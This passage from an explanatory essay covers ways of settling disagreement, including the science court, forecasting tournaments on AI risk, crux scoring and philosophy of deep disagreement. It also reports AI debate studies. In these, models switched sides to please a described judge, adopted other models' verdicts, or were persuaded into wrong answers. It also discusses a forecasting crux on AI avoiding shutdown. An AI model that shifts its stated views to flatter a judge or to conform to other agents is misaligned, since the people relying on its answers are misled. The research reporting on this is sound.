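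People who use the procedure tend to like it. In a 2005 evaluation by Australia's Administrative Appeals Tribunal, its members said that hearing the experts together made their evidence easier to compare in most cases. Hazel Genn evaluated a pilot in Manchester and reported in 2012 that judges were enthusiastic, though few cases had reached trial. A 2016 review by the Civil Justice Council, which advises on the English courts, found broad support among judges and lawyers, many of whom thought the procedure saved time.

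None of these evaluations measured whether the decisions were right, because nobody knew the correct answers. Gary Edmond, an Australian legal scholar, has criticised the claims made for the procedure on similar grounds. A confident expert may dominate a hesitant one, and two experts trained in the same tradition may agree on a shared mistake, much as pairs of AI advisers sometimes persuaded each other of the wrong answer. A judge is unlikely to reopen a point that both experts have agreed to in writing.

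### A court for scientific facts

In 1967, Arthur Kantrowitz, an American physicist who ran an industrial research laboratory, published *Proposal for an Institution for Scientific Judgment* in *Science*. The paper dealt with "mixed" government decisions, which depend partly on science and partly on politics. Governments took scientific advice on these decisions from people who often had strong views about the policy. Kantrowitz proposed to separate the scientific questions from the moral and political ones, to have different people act as advocates and judges, and to publish the judges' findings.

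In 1976 a task force of a White House advisory group, chaired by Kantrowitz, turned the proposal into a plan for an experiment. Newspapers were by then calling it the science court. The plan had these steps:

1. A government agency facing a disputed decision chooses the issue, and each side gets a case manager with scientific training.
2. Both sides approve a panel of judges, who are able scientists from neighbouring fields with no stake in the dispute. A referee runs the procedure.
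3. Each case manager lists the factual claims that matter most to that side. A claim has to concern the result of an experiment or observation, including one that somebody could carry out in future.
4. The other side accepts or challenges each claim. Accepted claims go straight into the published findings.
5. The sides try to reword the challenged claims until they agree. If they cannot, they present evidence and cross-examine each other in public.
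6. The judges publish their findings on what is left, say how uncertain they are, and identify research that would help. They make no recommendation about policy.

Such a panel could report how fumes at the levels measured in the city centre affect children, but the councillor would still have to decide how much an elderly visitor's journey mattered.

Unlike an ordinary trial, a science court would use scientists from neighboring fields as judges. They would know what a confound is, so they would avoid much of the trouble that mock jurors have. But they would still need a way to choose between premises when the evidence allowed more than one.

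### The hearings that followed

The federal government never held the experiment. The best-known attempt to use the plan came in 1977 in Minnesota, where farmers were fighting a high-voltage power line that two electricity cooperatives were building across their land. Governor Rudy Perpich offered a science court to examine the line's effects on health. The cooperatives wanted to limit the hearing to health and safety, but the farmers also wanted it to cover whether the state needed the line and why it should cross farmland. The two sides could not agree on terms, so the court never sat, and the cooperatives finished the line.

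Kantrowitz later ran smaller exercises at Dartmouth College. In a 1985 exercise, the physicists Richard Garwin and Edward Gerry argued over the technology for the Strategic Defense Initiative, Ronald Reagan's plan to shoot down nuclear missiles. The aim was to publish what both men accepted and what they still disputed. These exercises show that opposing experts will cooperate with the procedure. But the exercises had no power over any decision, so nobody had the farmers' reason to fight about the agenda.

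### Why the experts disagreed

In *Disputes Between Experts* (1973), the sociologist Allan Mazur studied expert disputes about fluoride in drinking water and radiation from nuclear power stations. He found that the scientists in both disputes argued much like anyone else in a heated controversy and often talked past each other. Many of their differences came from the premises they used to fill gaps in ambiguous data.

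Radiation is a good example. Scientists had data on high doses but needed an assumption to estimate the effects of low ones. Suppose a dose of 100 units gives cancer to 10 people in 1,000. If the harm is proportional to the dose, giving 1 unit to each of 200 million people would cause 20,000 cancers. If doses below 5 units are harmless, it would cause none. Both calculations are correct and fit the data.

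The sides could also be answering different questions. John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, who worked at a government laboratory, estimated that radiation would cause 32,000 extra cancer deaths a year if every American received the maximum average dose that the rules allowed. Their critics replied that power stations exposed people to a tiny fraction of that amount. Both claims could be true, and a case manager who had to accept or challenge the exact claim would probably have exposed the misunderstanding quickly.

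A science court would not have settled the dispute about low doses of radiation. Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, calculated in 1972 that an experiment to detect the expected genetic effect of 150 millirems, at the usual standard of statistical confidence, would need about eight billion mice. Weinberg used the term "trans-scientific" for questions of fact that science cannot answer, and a science court that took up such a question would honestly have to report that nobody knows the answer.

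### Can facts be separated from values?

Critics such as the sociologist Dorothy Nelkin and the physicist Barry Casper doubted that a panel could rule on the facts and leave the values to politicians. Somebody has to choose which facts to examine. In Minnesota, a hearing on health alone would have treated the farmers' main complaints as irrelevant. The judges also have to decide how much evidence is enough. If they call a risk "not established" until the proof is very strong, the finding will favour whoever wants to build, even though it sounds like a neutral statement about science. Critics also feared that the word "court" would give such findings more authority than they deserved.

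Kantrowitz answered that the separation of facts from politics did not have to be perfect to improve on the existing system, in which scientists mixed the two freely and nobody cross-examined them. Under the task force's rules, an opponent could object to any claim that contained a value judgment, such as "the line is safe", and demand a claim about voltages and measured effects instead. In 1979 Mazur tried something similar on the health effects of power lines with Andrew Marino and Robert Becker, two scientists who believed the lines were dangerous. The three reported that opposing scientists could set out their factual dispute separately from the argument about whether to build the lines.

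These replies best answer the complaint about the standard of proof. Judges who report a range of estimates, with the assumption behind each, leave the councillor to decide how much risk is too much. On low doses of radiation, the judges could publish both estimates, 20,000 and zero, and say that the data are not enough to choose between them. The replies work much less well for the farmers, who disagreed with the cooperatives about which questions deserved a hearing.

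## Forecasters who disagree about the risk from AI

Kantrowitz designed the science court for claims that people can test by experiment or observation. Nobody can run an experiment to find out how likely AI is to wipe out humanity this century, and no document records the answer. Well-informed people's estimates differ by a factor of a hundred or more.

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how people make predictions, has twice brought together forecasters who disagree about the risk from AI to see whether argument would bring their forecasts closer. The discussions had no judge, so each participant decided whether the other side had given them a reason to change their forecast.

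### The persuasion tournament of 2022

The first attempt was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Some were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics or other dangers, and the rest were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions over a year or two. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, they worked through four stages, with incentives both to predict accurately and to write explanations that improved other people's forecasts.

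The median AI expert's final estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the median superforecaster's was 0.38%. Neither group persuaded the other much, although they often agreed about what AI would be able to do in the next few years.

Some readers thought the superforecasters had not absorbed the arguments. A later survey of AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), found that those who knew least about AI safety were the least worried about a catastrophe. But this doesn't show that knowing less made them less worried, because people who find the danger implausible have less reason to read about it.

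### Eight weeks of argument

The institute tested this explanation in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree and what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the results. The institute recruited 11 sceptics (nine superforecasters and two domain experts) and 11 people concerned about AI, most of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the project's funder.

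The participants forecast the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, which meant either human extinction or a collapse that left fewer than a million people, or almost no economy, for at least a million years.

| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median hours spent | 80 | 31 |
| Median forecast at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median forecast at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
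| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

The sceptics read a set of arguments for taking the risk seriously, and most of them attended question sessions with AI risk experts. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, and the two tried to summarise each other's views. By the end, both groups could list the other side's best arguments in much the same terms as the other side did, so misunderstanding is a poor explanation for their remaining disagreement.

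The concerned group's median forecast fell by five points, but argument probably caused little of the drop. Of the six members who lowered their forecasts, three cited how governments and the public were responding to AI after the release of GPT-4 just before the project began. Only one cited something that sounds like a point from the debate, a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans appeared.

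This record is much worse than that of the AI advisers who looked for cruxes in exam questions and nearly always ended up agreeing. But those advisers often gave way too easily, and people who have thought about their views for years have better reasons to keep them. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had joined adversarial collaborations on other subjects reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported that they had not, and 41% gave more complicated answers. Those scholars could often run a new study together, which people arguing about the year 2100 cannot do.

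### How to score a crux

The search for cruxes draws heavily on "double crux", a technique published in 2016 by the Center for Applied Rationality, a Californian nonprofit that runs workshops on reasoning. Each person looks for a crux, a narrower claim on which their answer to the main question depends. A double crux is a claim that is a crux for both people. Suppose A wants to close the city centre to cars and B doesn't. If A would change their mind on learning that drivers won't take the bus, and B would on learning that they will, the two can stop arguing about the closure and investigate whether drivers will take the bus.

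A single claim would seldom reverse the view of someone who thinks in probabilities. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore scored each possible crux by the expected change in a person's forecast from learning the answer. A question scores well if the answer would change the forecast a lot and the person is unsure what it will be.

In their example, a forecaster called Alice puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that by 2030 AI systems will copy themselves and avoid being shut down. If they do, she will raise her forecast to 28%. If they do not, she must lower it to about 15.7%, because the two forecasts, weighted by their probabilities, must average to her current 20%. Her forecast will therefore rise by 8 points or fall by 4.3, so the expected movement is 0.35 × 8 + 0.65 × 4.3 = 5.6 points.

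The published scores use logarithms instead of points, because a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. If *p* is the present forecast and *q* is the forecast after the answer, the size of the change is:

*D*(*q*) = *q* log₁₀(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) log₁₀((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))

For Alice, *D* is 0.00797 if the answer is yes and 0.00266 if it is no, so the question scores 0.35 × 0.00797 + 0.65 × 0.00266 = 0.0045. Knowing for certain whether the catastrophe would happen would score 0.217. Her crux scores about 2% of that, which made it one of the better questions by the concerned group's standards.

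The participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes and made forecasts on the most promising ones, nearly all of which concerned events by 2030. The median value of each person's best question was 5.3% of the value of knowing the outcome for certain in the concerned group, and 9.5% among the sceptics.

Dramatic events can make poor cruxes because forecasters may think them unlikely. The median sceptic would have raised their estimate of the risk from AI from 0.1% to 1.3% if AI caused two disasters of increasing size by 2030, but gave those disasters only a 0.25% chance. A sceptic at 0.1% also cannot consistently see more than a 10% chance of later rising above 1%, because the average of their possible later estimates, weighted by probability, would then exceed 0.1%.

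### The best crux and what it would close

The most useful question for bringing the two groups together was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could plan their own replication, acquire resources and avoid being shut down in the real world. METR, then called ARC Evals, tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

Rosenberg and colleagues work through the forecasts of a typical pair, a sceptic they call Blake and a concerned participant they call Yael:

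1. Blake's forecast of catastrophe is 0.2% and Yael's is 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 points.
2. If the answer is yes, Blake will move to 0.22% and Yael to 30.5%, and the gap will grow to 30.3 points.
3. If the answer is no, Blake will move to 0.196% and Yael to 19.4%, and the gap will shrink to 19.2 points.
4. Blake thinks a yes is 15% likely and Yael 31.5%. The method combines these into 22%.
5. The expected gap is therefore 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2, or about 21.6 points.

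So the best crux would be expected to narrow the gap of nearly 23 points by about one point. Rosenberg and colleagues give the reduction as 5.35%, using a logarithmic measure of disagreement. If disagreement is measured in percentage points instead, Blake and Yael's forecasts imply a reduction of a little under 5%.

Nearly all of this expected agreement comes from the case in which METR finds nothing and Yael becomes less worried. Blake's estimate hardly changes either way. The median sceptic would react more strongly, raising their estimate to 1% if the answer were yes, but gave that answer only a 1% chance.

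The answers to other questions would be expected to widen the disagreement. One was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, would halve their own estimates of the risk by 2030. If they did, the median concerned participant would lower their estimate from 25% to 6%, while the median sceptic wouldn't change theirs. The sceptics' best question was whether superforecasters would become more worried. Each group treated the judgement of people like themselves as evidence, much as a court treats testimony, and the groups disagreed about whose judgement to trust.

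These scores are rough. The concerned group's median forecast after the two escalating disasters was 37% when people spent ten minutes on the question and 17% when they spent an hour. Participants also expected new AI policies to make little difference to their forecasts, yet some lowered theirs that spring because of attention from governments.

### Why people with different priors can go on disagreeing

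A theorem that the mathematician Robert Aumann proved in 1976 suggests that this sort of standoff is irrational. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* explains that rational people with identical priors must have identical final probabilities if those probabilities and their rationality are common knowledge. A prior is what a person believes before seeing the evidence. Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

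Suppose two transport planners both start at 50% on whether most drivers will switch to the bus. One studies a town where drivers switched. That result is four times as likely if the claim is true, so this planner moves to 80%. The other studies a town where drivers did not switch, and moves to 20%. Once they exchange these numbers, each can work out how strong the other's evidence must be without hearing about the other's town. If the towns are independent, the evidence cancels out and both planners should return to 50%, since a planner who still disagreed would be ignoring evidence.

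The forecasters knew one another's numbers and reasons but started from different priors. The sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and that humanity has survived for a very long time. The concerned group started from the observation that when a more intelligent species arrives, less intelligent ones often die out, as large mammals did on most continents after humans reached them. Both observations are accurate, but the forecasters disagreed about which set of past cases AI belongs with, and no record can settle that.

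The theorem also requires each side to regard the other as rational, and the groups did not meet this condition either. One sceptic said the alignment researchers "seem to think very differently to me", and saw no reason to follow them if they changed their minds.

Two people with different priors can update correctly on the same evidence and still disagree as much as before. Suppose a sceptic at 0.1% and a concerned forecaster at 25% both learn something that is ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if one is not. The sceptic should move to 1% and the concerned forecaster to 77%. Both have multiplied their odds by ten, so the ratio between their odds is unchanged, while the gap in percentage points has tripled. To bring the sceptic up to 25%, the evidence would have to be 333 times as likely if a catastrophe is coming, and an argument that both have already heard is not evidence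 of that strength.

A prior also includes beliefs about what new evidence would mean. The participants considered a future in which the world economy grows by more than 15% in a single year before 2070. Ten of the 22 thought this would make a catastrophe more likely, since it would mean AI had become very powerful. Eight thought it would make one less likely, since it would mean people had managed to control powerful AI. The other four would not have changed their forecasts. Both groups of forecasters included some people who would raise their estimate of the risk and some who would lower it.

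People can still argue about priors. The economist Robin Hanson has argued that someone who traces a prior to an accident, such as their upbringing or training, has a reason to doubt it. People can also argue about whether a comparison is apt, and the participant who reconsidered how often species died out after humans appeared changed a forecast. But arguments of this kind persuaded very few people in eight weeks.

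### What has happened since

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares forecasts on 38 questions from the 2022 tournament with what happened. Both superforecasters and experts underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025. Across four such measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

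Across all 38 short-term questions, the forecasters who were more worried about AI and those who were less worried were about equally accurate. Forecasters who did well on these questions were no more or less worried about long-term risks than those who did badly. So far, a good short-term record is little help in deciding whose forecasts for 2100 to believe.

At least one of the 2023 cruxes also appears to have come true. The crux was whether AI would be responsible for solving one of a list of famous mathematical problems, including the Millennium Prize Problems, by 2030. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis is one of the Millennium problems (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). The proof runs to 17 million lines of computer code, and Williams (2026),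 in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that independent mathematicians checked it with several programs. For the crux to resolve formally, a panel still has to rule that AI supplied the key pieces.

The sceptics gave this event a 20% chance, and the concerned group gave it 10%. Although the event would be spectacular, it was a weak crux that could leave the dispute unchanged, because neither group's forecast of catastrophe depended much on it. The median sceptic's forecast was 0.12% if the event happened and 0.10% if it did not. The concerned group's medians were 20% if it happened and 23.75% if it did not, so many of them expected to find the event slightly reassuring.

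Nobody appears to have published new forecasts from the 22 participants, so it is unclear whether they have changed their views as they expected to. AI researchers in general now expect human-level AI sooner. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes surveys in which the median date moved from 2061 to 2047. But an earlier date doesn't necessarily mean a higher chance of catastrophe. The institute now repeatedly surveys the same panel of experts, which should give better evidence about who changes their forecasts and why.

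### Beyond argument, or waiting for events

One reading of the 2023 project is that argument cannot settle premises like these. The participants understood each other, had weeks to talk, and still trusted different people and different kinds of reasoning. The sceptics distrusted long chains of theoretical argument on any subject, so another theoretical argument was unlikely to persuade them.

The other reading is that argument had settled as much as it could and only events can settle the rest. This fits the reasons people gave for changing their forecasts, the sceptics' statements that a real demonstration of dangerous abilities would worry them, and what the two groups agreed on. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. They also gave similar chances, 30%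 and 40%, to AI causing extinction, halving the population or making human life miserable within the next thousand years. Much of the dispute was about timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450.

The second reading has more support, but it is less reassuring than it seems. Most of the cruxes will be resolved by the end of 2030, but the participants expected the answers to leave most of the gap between the two groups in place. Reaching 2100 without a catastrophe would be only weak evidence about who had been right, and a catastrophe might leave nobody to learn from it. The sceptics put the probability of reaching 2100 without a catastrophe at 99.88% and the concerned group put it at 80%, so that outcome would favour the sceptics by a ratio of only 1.25 to 1.

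A government cannot wait that long for the disagreement to be settled, and does not need to if it would make the same decision on either forecast. One sceptic thought a 1% chance of AI killing most of humanity called for the same policies as a 25% chance.

Waiting works better for the councillor, who wants to know how many drivers will switch to the bus. The city could close its centre to cars for a year and count the bus passengers. A and B would still have to agree beforehand on how many would be enough, because after the trial each would have a reason to choose a number that suited their case.

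## Disputes about values

Suppose the city runs that trial. At the end of the year, supporters and opponents of the closure both accept these results:

- The air in the centre is cleaner, and as a result the children who live there had 40 fewer asthma attacks.
- The shops took as much as before.
- Half the people who used to drive in now take the bus.
- About 300 elderly visitors cannot manage the bus, and most of them have stopped coming.

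A science court would have stopped here and left the rest to politicians, although supporters and opponents still disagree about closing the centre. When the debate began, model B accepted model A's principle that the city should adopt any measure that cleans the air without reducing the shops' takings. That principle now favours closure, so B drops it and objects that it ignores people who cannot take the bus.

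The American philosopher Charles Stevenson described this situation in *Ethics and Language* (1944). People disagree in belief when they hold beliefs that cannot all be true, and in attitude when they want things that cannot all happen. Either counts as disagreement only if at least one of them wants to settle the difference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson*, Yale denied him tenure, apparently because the book concluded that reason might not be able to resolve some ethical disputes.

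Most moral arguments involve both kinds of disagreement. In *Facts and Values*, Stevenson (1963) gives the example of a union that wants higher wages and a company that opposes them. They may disagree about the cost of living or the company's profits, but their attitudes determine which facts are relevant. If the company points out that wages were far lower fifty years ago, the union will call this irrelevant, because it is unlikely to change what either side wants. If the company comes to favour the higher wage, the argument ends, even if the two sides still disagree about the cost of living.

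Facts can change attitudes. A child who learns that a live coal burns no longer wants to touch it. But Stevenson thought that people usually cannot tell at the start of an argument whether agreeing on the facts would lead them to want the same thing. The city's four results do not prove that only a difference in values remains. Opponents may believe that the visitors who stopped coming are now lonely and falling ill. If a survey found those visitors happily shopping elsewhere, some opponents might change sides, while others might still think it wrong to shut 300 people out of their own city centre.

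Many philosophers think moral disagreements are disagreements in belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* explains that on this view, if Jane thinks eating meat is wrong and Eric denies it, they cannot both be right. One side in the city would then be mistaken about whose interests should come first. This makes little practical difference to the councillor, who has no report or experiment to show which side is mistaken.

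### Disagreements too deep for argument

In *The Logic of Deep Disagreements* (2005, first published in 1985), Fogelin argues that people in some disputes lack the shared beliefs and preferences they need to argue. In other disputes these guide the argument, though people seldom mention them. Two people planning their errands can reason about whether to buy the fish or the ice cream last because both want fresh fish and frozen ice cream. Two baseball fans who disagree about how many triples a player hit can look it up because both trust the record book.

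A deep disagreement is a clash between these background commitments, which Fogelin calls framework propositions. People can be unbiased and consistent, accept the same facts, and still disagree. One of his examples is affirmative action quotas. Opponents object that quotas benefit some people who never suffered discrimination and burden others who never gained from it. Supporters reply that one group wronged another and owes it a remedy. The two sides could agree on all the history and statistics, but one assumes only individuals have moral claims and the other assumes groups have them too.

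Fogelin doubts that debating the framework proposition directly would help, because people hold such propositions as part of a whole system of beliefs and ways of living. Someone who believes that a fertilised egg has a soul may defend that belief by appealing to revelation and faith, which an opponent may not accept as reasons. Fogelin concludes that argument is impossible in such cases and only persuasion is left. If he is right, a judge who hears a debate about quotas can check the reasoning on both sides, but has no rational way to choose between their starting points.

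Lugg (1986), in *Deep Disagreement and Informal Logic*, replies that people do argue about quotas and abortion, sometimes very well, and that they share a great many beliefs when they do. He sees common ground as a product of argument. Each side can reveal strengths in its own view and weaknesses in the other, and the two can negotiate a position that both can live with for a time. Lugg thought the debate about quotas was already moving towards such a position. That now looks optimistic. When the US Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina in 2023, the justices still disagreed about whether to focus on individual applicants or on the history of racial groups.

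Feldman points out in *Deep Disagreement, Rational Resolutions, and Critical Thinking* (2005) that two people can also resolve a disagreement by both suspending judgement. If two fans find that equally reliable encyclopedias name different winners of the 1955 World Series, both should suspend judgement about who won until they find a reason to distrust one of the books. Feldman thinks the same applies to whether groups have moral claims. The evidence supports the proposition, counts against it or is neutral, and rational people who share all their evidence should end up with the same view. He accepts that this may leave the question itself open.

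Feldman's answer does not help a councillor who has to vote. It also suits beliefs better than preferences. Someone can suspend judgement about whether groups have moral claims, but it is hard to see what it would mean to suspend concern for 300 elderly visitors. Fogelin mentions in a note that differences in preferences can also cause deep disagreements, though his essay is mostly about beliefs.

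In another reply, Dale Turner and Larry Wright distinguish the claim that argument cannot resolve some disputes from the more radical claim that no rational means can. Opponents of the closure might change their minds after spending a week with a child who has asthma, and supporters might change theirs after trying to get a wheelchair onto the number 12 bus. These experiences could be good reasons to reconsider, even though they are not arguments.

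### Models that defend their own answers

In an AI debate about a moral question, the judge has to choose a side, however deep the disagreement. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, studied what influences that choice. They collected 300 questions, most of them moral dilemmas. One is whether a personal trainer should claim more certifications than they have, and another is whether a scientist should continue a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction. The debaters were o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the judge was a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku.

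To measure the models' beliefs, the researchers asked each model every question five times and took its most common answer. They then reworded the questions and dropped any on which a model's answer changed, which left 145. They acknowledge that this is a fairly weak test of belief. Dropping questions this way probably also removed many of the hardest dilemmas.

In some sessions, a model could choose which side to defend after reading a description of the judge that was written to conflict with the model's own answer. For example, a model that put duty above retribution was told to expect a vindictive judge who favoured vigilante justice. All four models often switched to the side the described judge would prefer, but seldom switched without a description. Claude and Gemini switched more often when they would face no opponent, and the two OpenAI models switched more often when they would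 face one. The actual judge, Haiku, did not play any of these characters and had instructions to be objective.

Speaking order also mattered. In sequential debates, the second debater could read the first one's argument before replying and had the last word in each of three rounds. The second debater won significantly more than half the time in five of the six pairings of models. In simultaneous debates, neither model saw the other's argument until both had finished the round, and the researchers could show the judge the same arguments in either order. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) cites evidence that human moral judgements also change with the order in which people read about situations.

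All four models were more persuasive when they defended their own answers. Carro and colleagues take this as support for debate's central assumption that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. But Haiku, the judge, may have shared the debaters' moral views, in which case a model defending its own answer would usually have been defending Haiku's answer too. In simultaneous debates, Haiku made 24 decisions on each question, and the side it chose more often won 84.5% of them on average, whichever models were arguing. A judge deciding by coin toss would average about 58%. The researchers did not ask Haiku for its answers before the debates, so they could not test whether it shared the debaters' views or tell whether a debate had changed its verdict.

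The researchers also had GPT-5 compare the arguments each model had written for and against its own answer. GPT-5 tended to rate the arguments against the model's own answer as clearer, more relevant and better supported, even though the models were less likely to win when arguing that side. Carro and colleagues suggest that defending something one does not believe takes more effort and produces more elaborate arguments. A less plausible position may also need more explanation. Either way, Haiku's verdicts depended on something besides the qualities GPT-5 rated.

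The study cannot show whether debate led to better verdicts, because there were no correct answers to compare them with. Even if models argue more persuasively for what they believe, this helps the judge only when their beliefs are right. A model with a mistaken moral view would argue more persuasively for that view too.

### Models that try to agree

Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, left out the judge and had the debating models look for a verdict they could agree on. The models debated 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers chose posts on which commenters had disagreed the most. The models could blame the writer, the other people, everyone or no one, or ask for more information. They were told to find the correct verdict and not to change their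 minds merely to reach agreement.

In one version of the experiment, two models answered at the same time, read each other's explanations and answered again, for up to four rounds. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed immediately on 66.1% of the posts and eventually on another 24.5%. Claude changed its verdict on 28.2% of the posts and GPT-4.1 on 3.1%. When GPT-4.1 debated Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini changed its verdict on 41.2% of the posts and GPT-4.1 on six out of 1,000.

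So when GPT-4.1 and another model disagreed at first but agreed later, the other model had usually adopted GPT-4.1's verdict. This made the outcomes more lenient, because GPT-4.1 initially sided with the writer in about four-fifths of cases, while the other two models did so in just over half. Different models could have reached a different consensus on the same quarrels.

In another version, the models answered in turn, and each could see the verdicts already given in that round. GPT-4.1 and Gemini were now much more likely than Claude to follow the earlier speakers. GPT-4.1 had rarely changed a verdict after committing to it, but it was easily influenced if it saw another model's verdict first. The order of speaking, which has nothing to do with who behaved badly, could therefore affect who got the blame.

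The models' reasons changed along with their verdicts. A separate model identified up to five values in each explanation, such as honesty or respect for personal boundaries. The overlap between the debaters' values rose by 30% to 60% when they started out disagreeing and later agreed, but by only 6% to 17% when they never agreed. The overlap could have risen without one model's reasons persuading the other, because a model that changed its verdict for some other reason would still need to justify the new one and could repeat its partner's reasons.

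### Whose judgement counts

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell want to use debates about values to find out what people would think if they had all the relevant knowledge and unlimited time, and if somebody pointed out their biases. Philosophers call this reflective equilibrium. Irving and Askell do not expect AI systems to discover moral truths that people would reject. A person's immediate preference between two options may be hasty, but their preference after hearing a good argument should be closer to reflective equilibrium. Debaters have an incentive to find the arguments that would make the most difference.

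One of their examples is an experiment in which US employers were less likely to respond to a CV if the applicant's name sounded African American. If a debater had to state that reason openly, some judges might recognise it as racist and reject it. People can see this as an improvement without knowing which applicant is best, because most already agree that an applicant's name should not matter. Debate would help judges apply a value they already hold, and Fogelin thinks argument works in such cases.

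Irving and Askell expect that the same process could leave a judge more biased if the judge welcomes arguments for a prejudice. They guess that debate helps judges above some level of ability and harms those below it, but they do not know where that level is or whether most people reach it.

Even excellent judges may disagree about values. One councillor might have a daughter with asthma, and another a mother who cannot manage the bus. Both might hear every good argument, think for as long as they like, and still vote differently. Irving and Askell expect some disagreements between people and between cultures to persist even in reflective equilibrium. If so, whoever chooses the judge can sometimes decide the outcome. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) provides some evidence of this. AI models played jurors in controversial criminal cases, and their verdicts depended partly on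 their assigned ideology and their affinity with the defendant.

One remedy is to select and train better judges, as forecasting researchers did with superforecasters. This could help find people who notice bad arguments and are willing to change their minds. It would not provide a way to choose between the two councillors, because both may have these skills, and using a selection test that favoured either of them would mean taking a side in their dispute.

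A panel reduces the influence of any one judge. A larger random panel, like a larger jury, is more likely to vote as most of the city's residents would after hearing all the arguments. But the panel's vote cannot show that most residents are right, and those who disagree may see no reason to accept the majority's view.

Irving and Askell also suggest that an AI system should recognise when a question depends on a disagreement between people. It could then choose an action that is reasonable whoever is right, or leave people to deliberate further. They think doing nothing is usually a safe fallback. That makes sense for a decision that might be catastrophic, but in the city, doing nothing means letting the cars back in, which is what opponents of the closure want.

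The choice of judge matters less when a decision affects only one person. If two models debate where someone should go on holiday, the traveller is the obvious judge. Irving and Askell mostly discuss aligning an AI system with an individual's values, because even that is difficult.

### A statement that a group can endorse

A mediator can look for something both sides would accept without deciding which of them is right. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, published in *Science* in 2024, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine, named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Their experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, who discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. They worked in small groups:

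1. Each member privately wrote an opinion.
2. A language model used these opinions to draft several statements for the whole group.
3. Another model predicted how each member would rank the drafts, and the system chose the one that did best overall.
4. The members criticised that statement, and the system used their criticisms to produce a revised one.

Participants preferred the machine's statements to those written by human mediators 56% of the time. The human mediators were ordinary participants, so the result does not show that the machine would outperform a professional. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points after the process. The revised statements gave weight to dissenting members' criticisms while still reflecting the majority's view. Results were similar in an online citizens' assembly demographically representative of the UK population.

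These measures suit disputes about values better than a judge's verdict does, because the group needs to find out, among other things, what its members can accept. They are less suitable for disputes about facts. The Habermas Machine does not check factual claims, so a group that wrongly believed the closure had ruined the shops could endorse a statement saying so. A statement can also win support by being vague. Nearly everyone might agree that the city should "protect both clean air and access to the centre", but the councillor still wouldn't know how to vote.

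A more useful statement might propose keeping the centre closed and running a door-to-door minibus for people who cannot manage the ordinary bus. Both camps could support that without agreeing on whether the children or the elderly visitors matter more. They would face that question again if the city could no longer afford the minibus.
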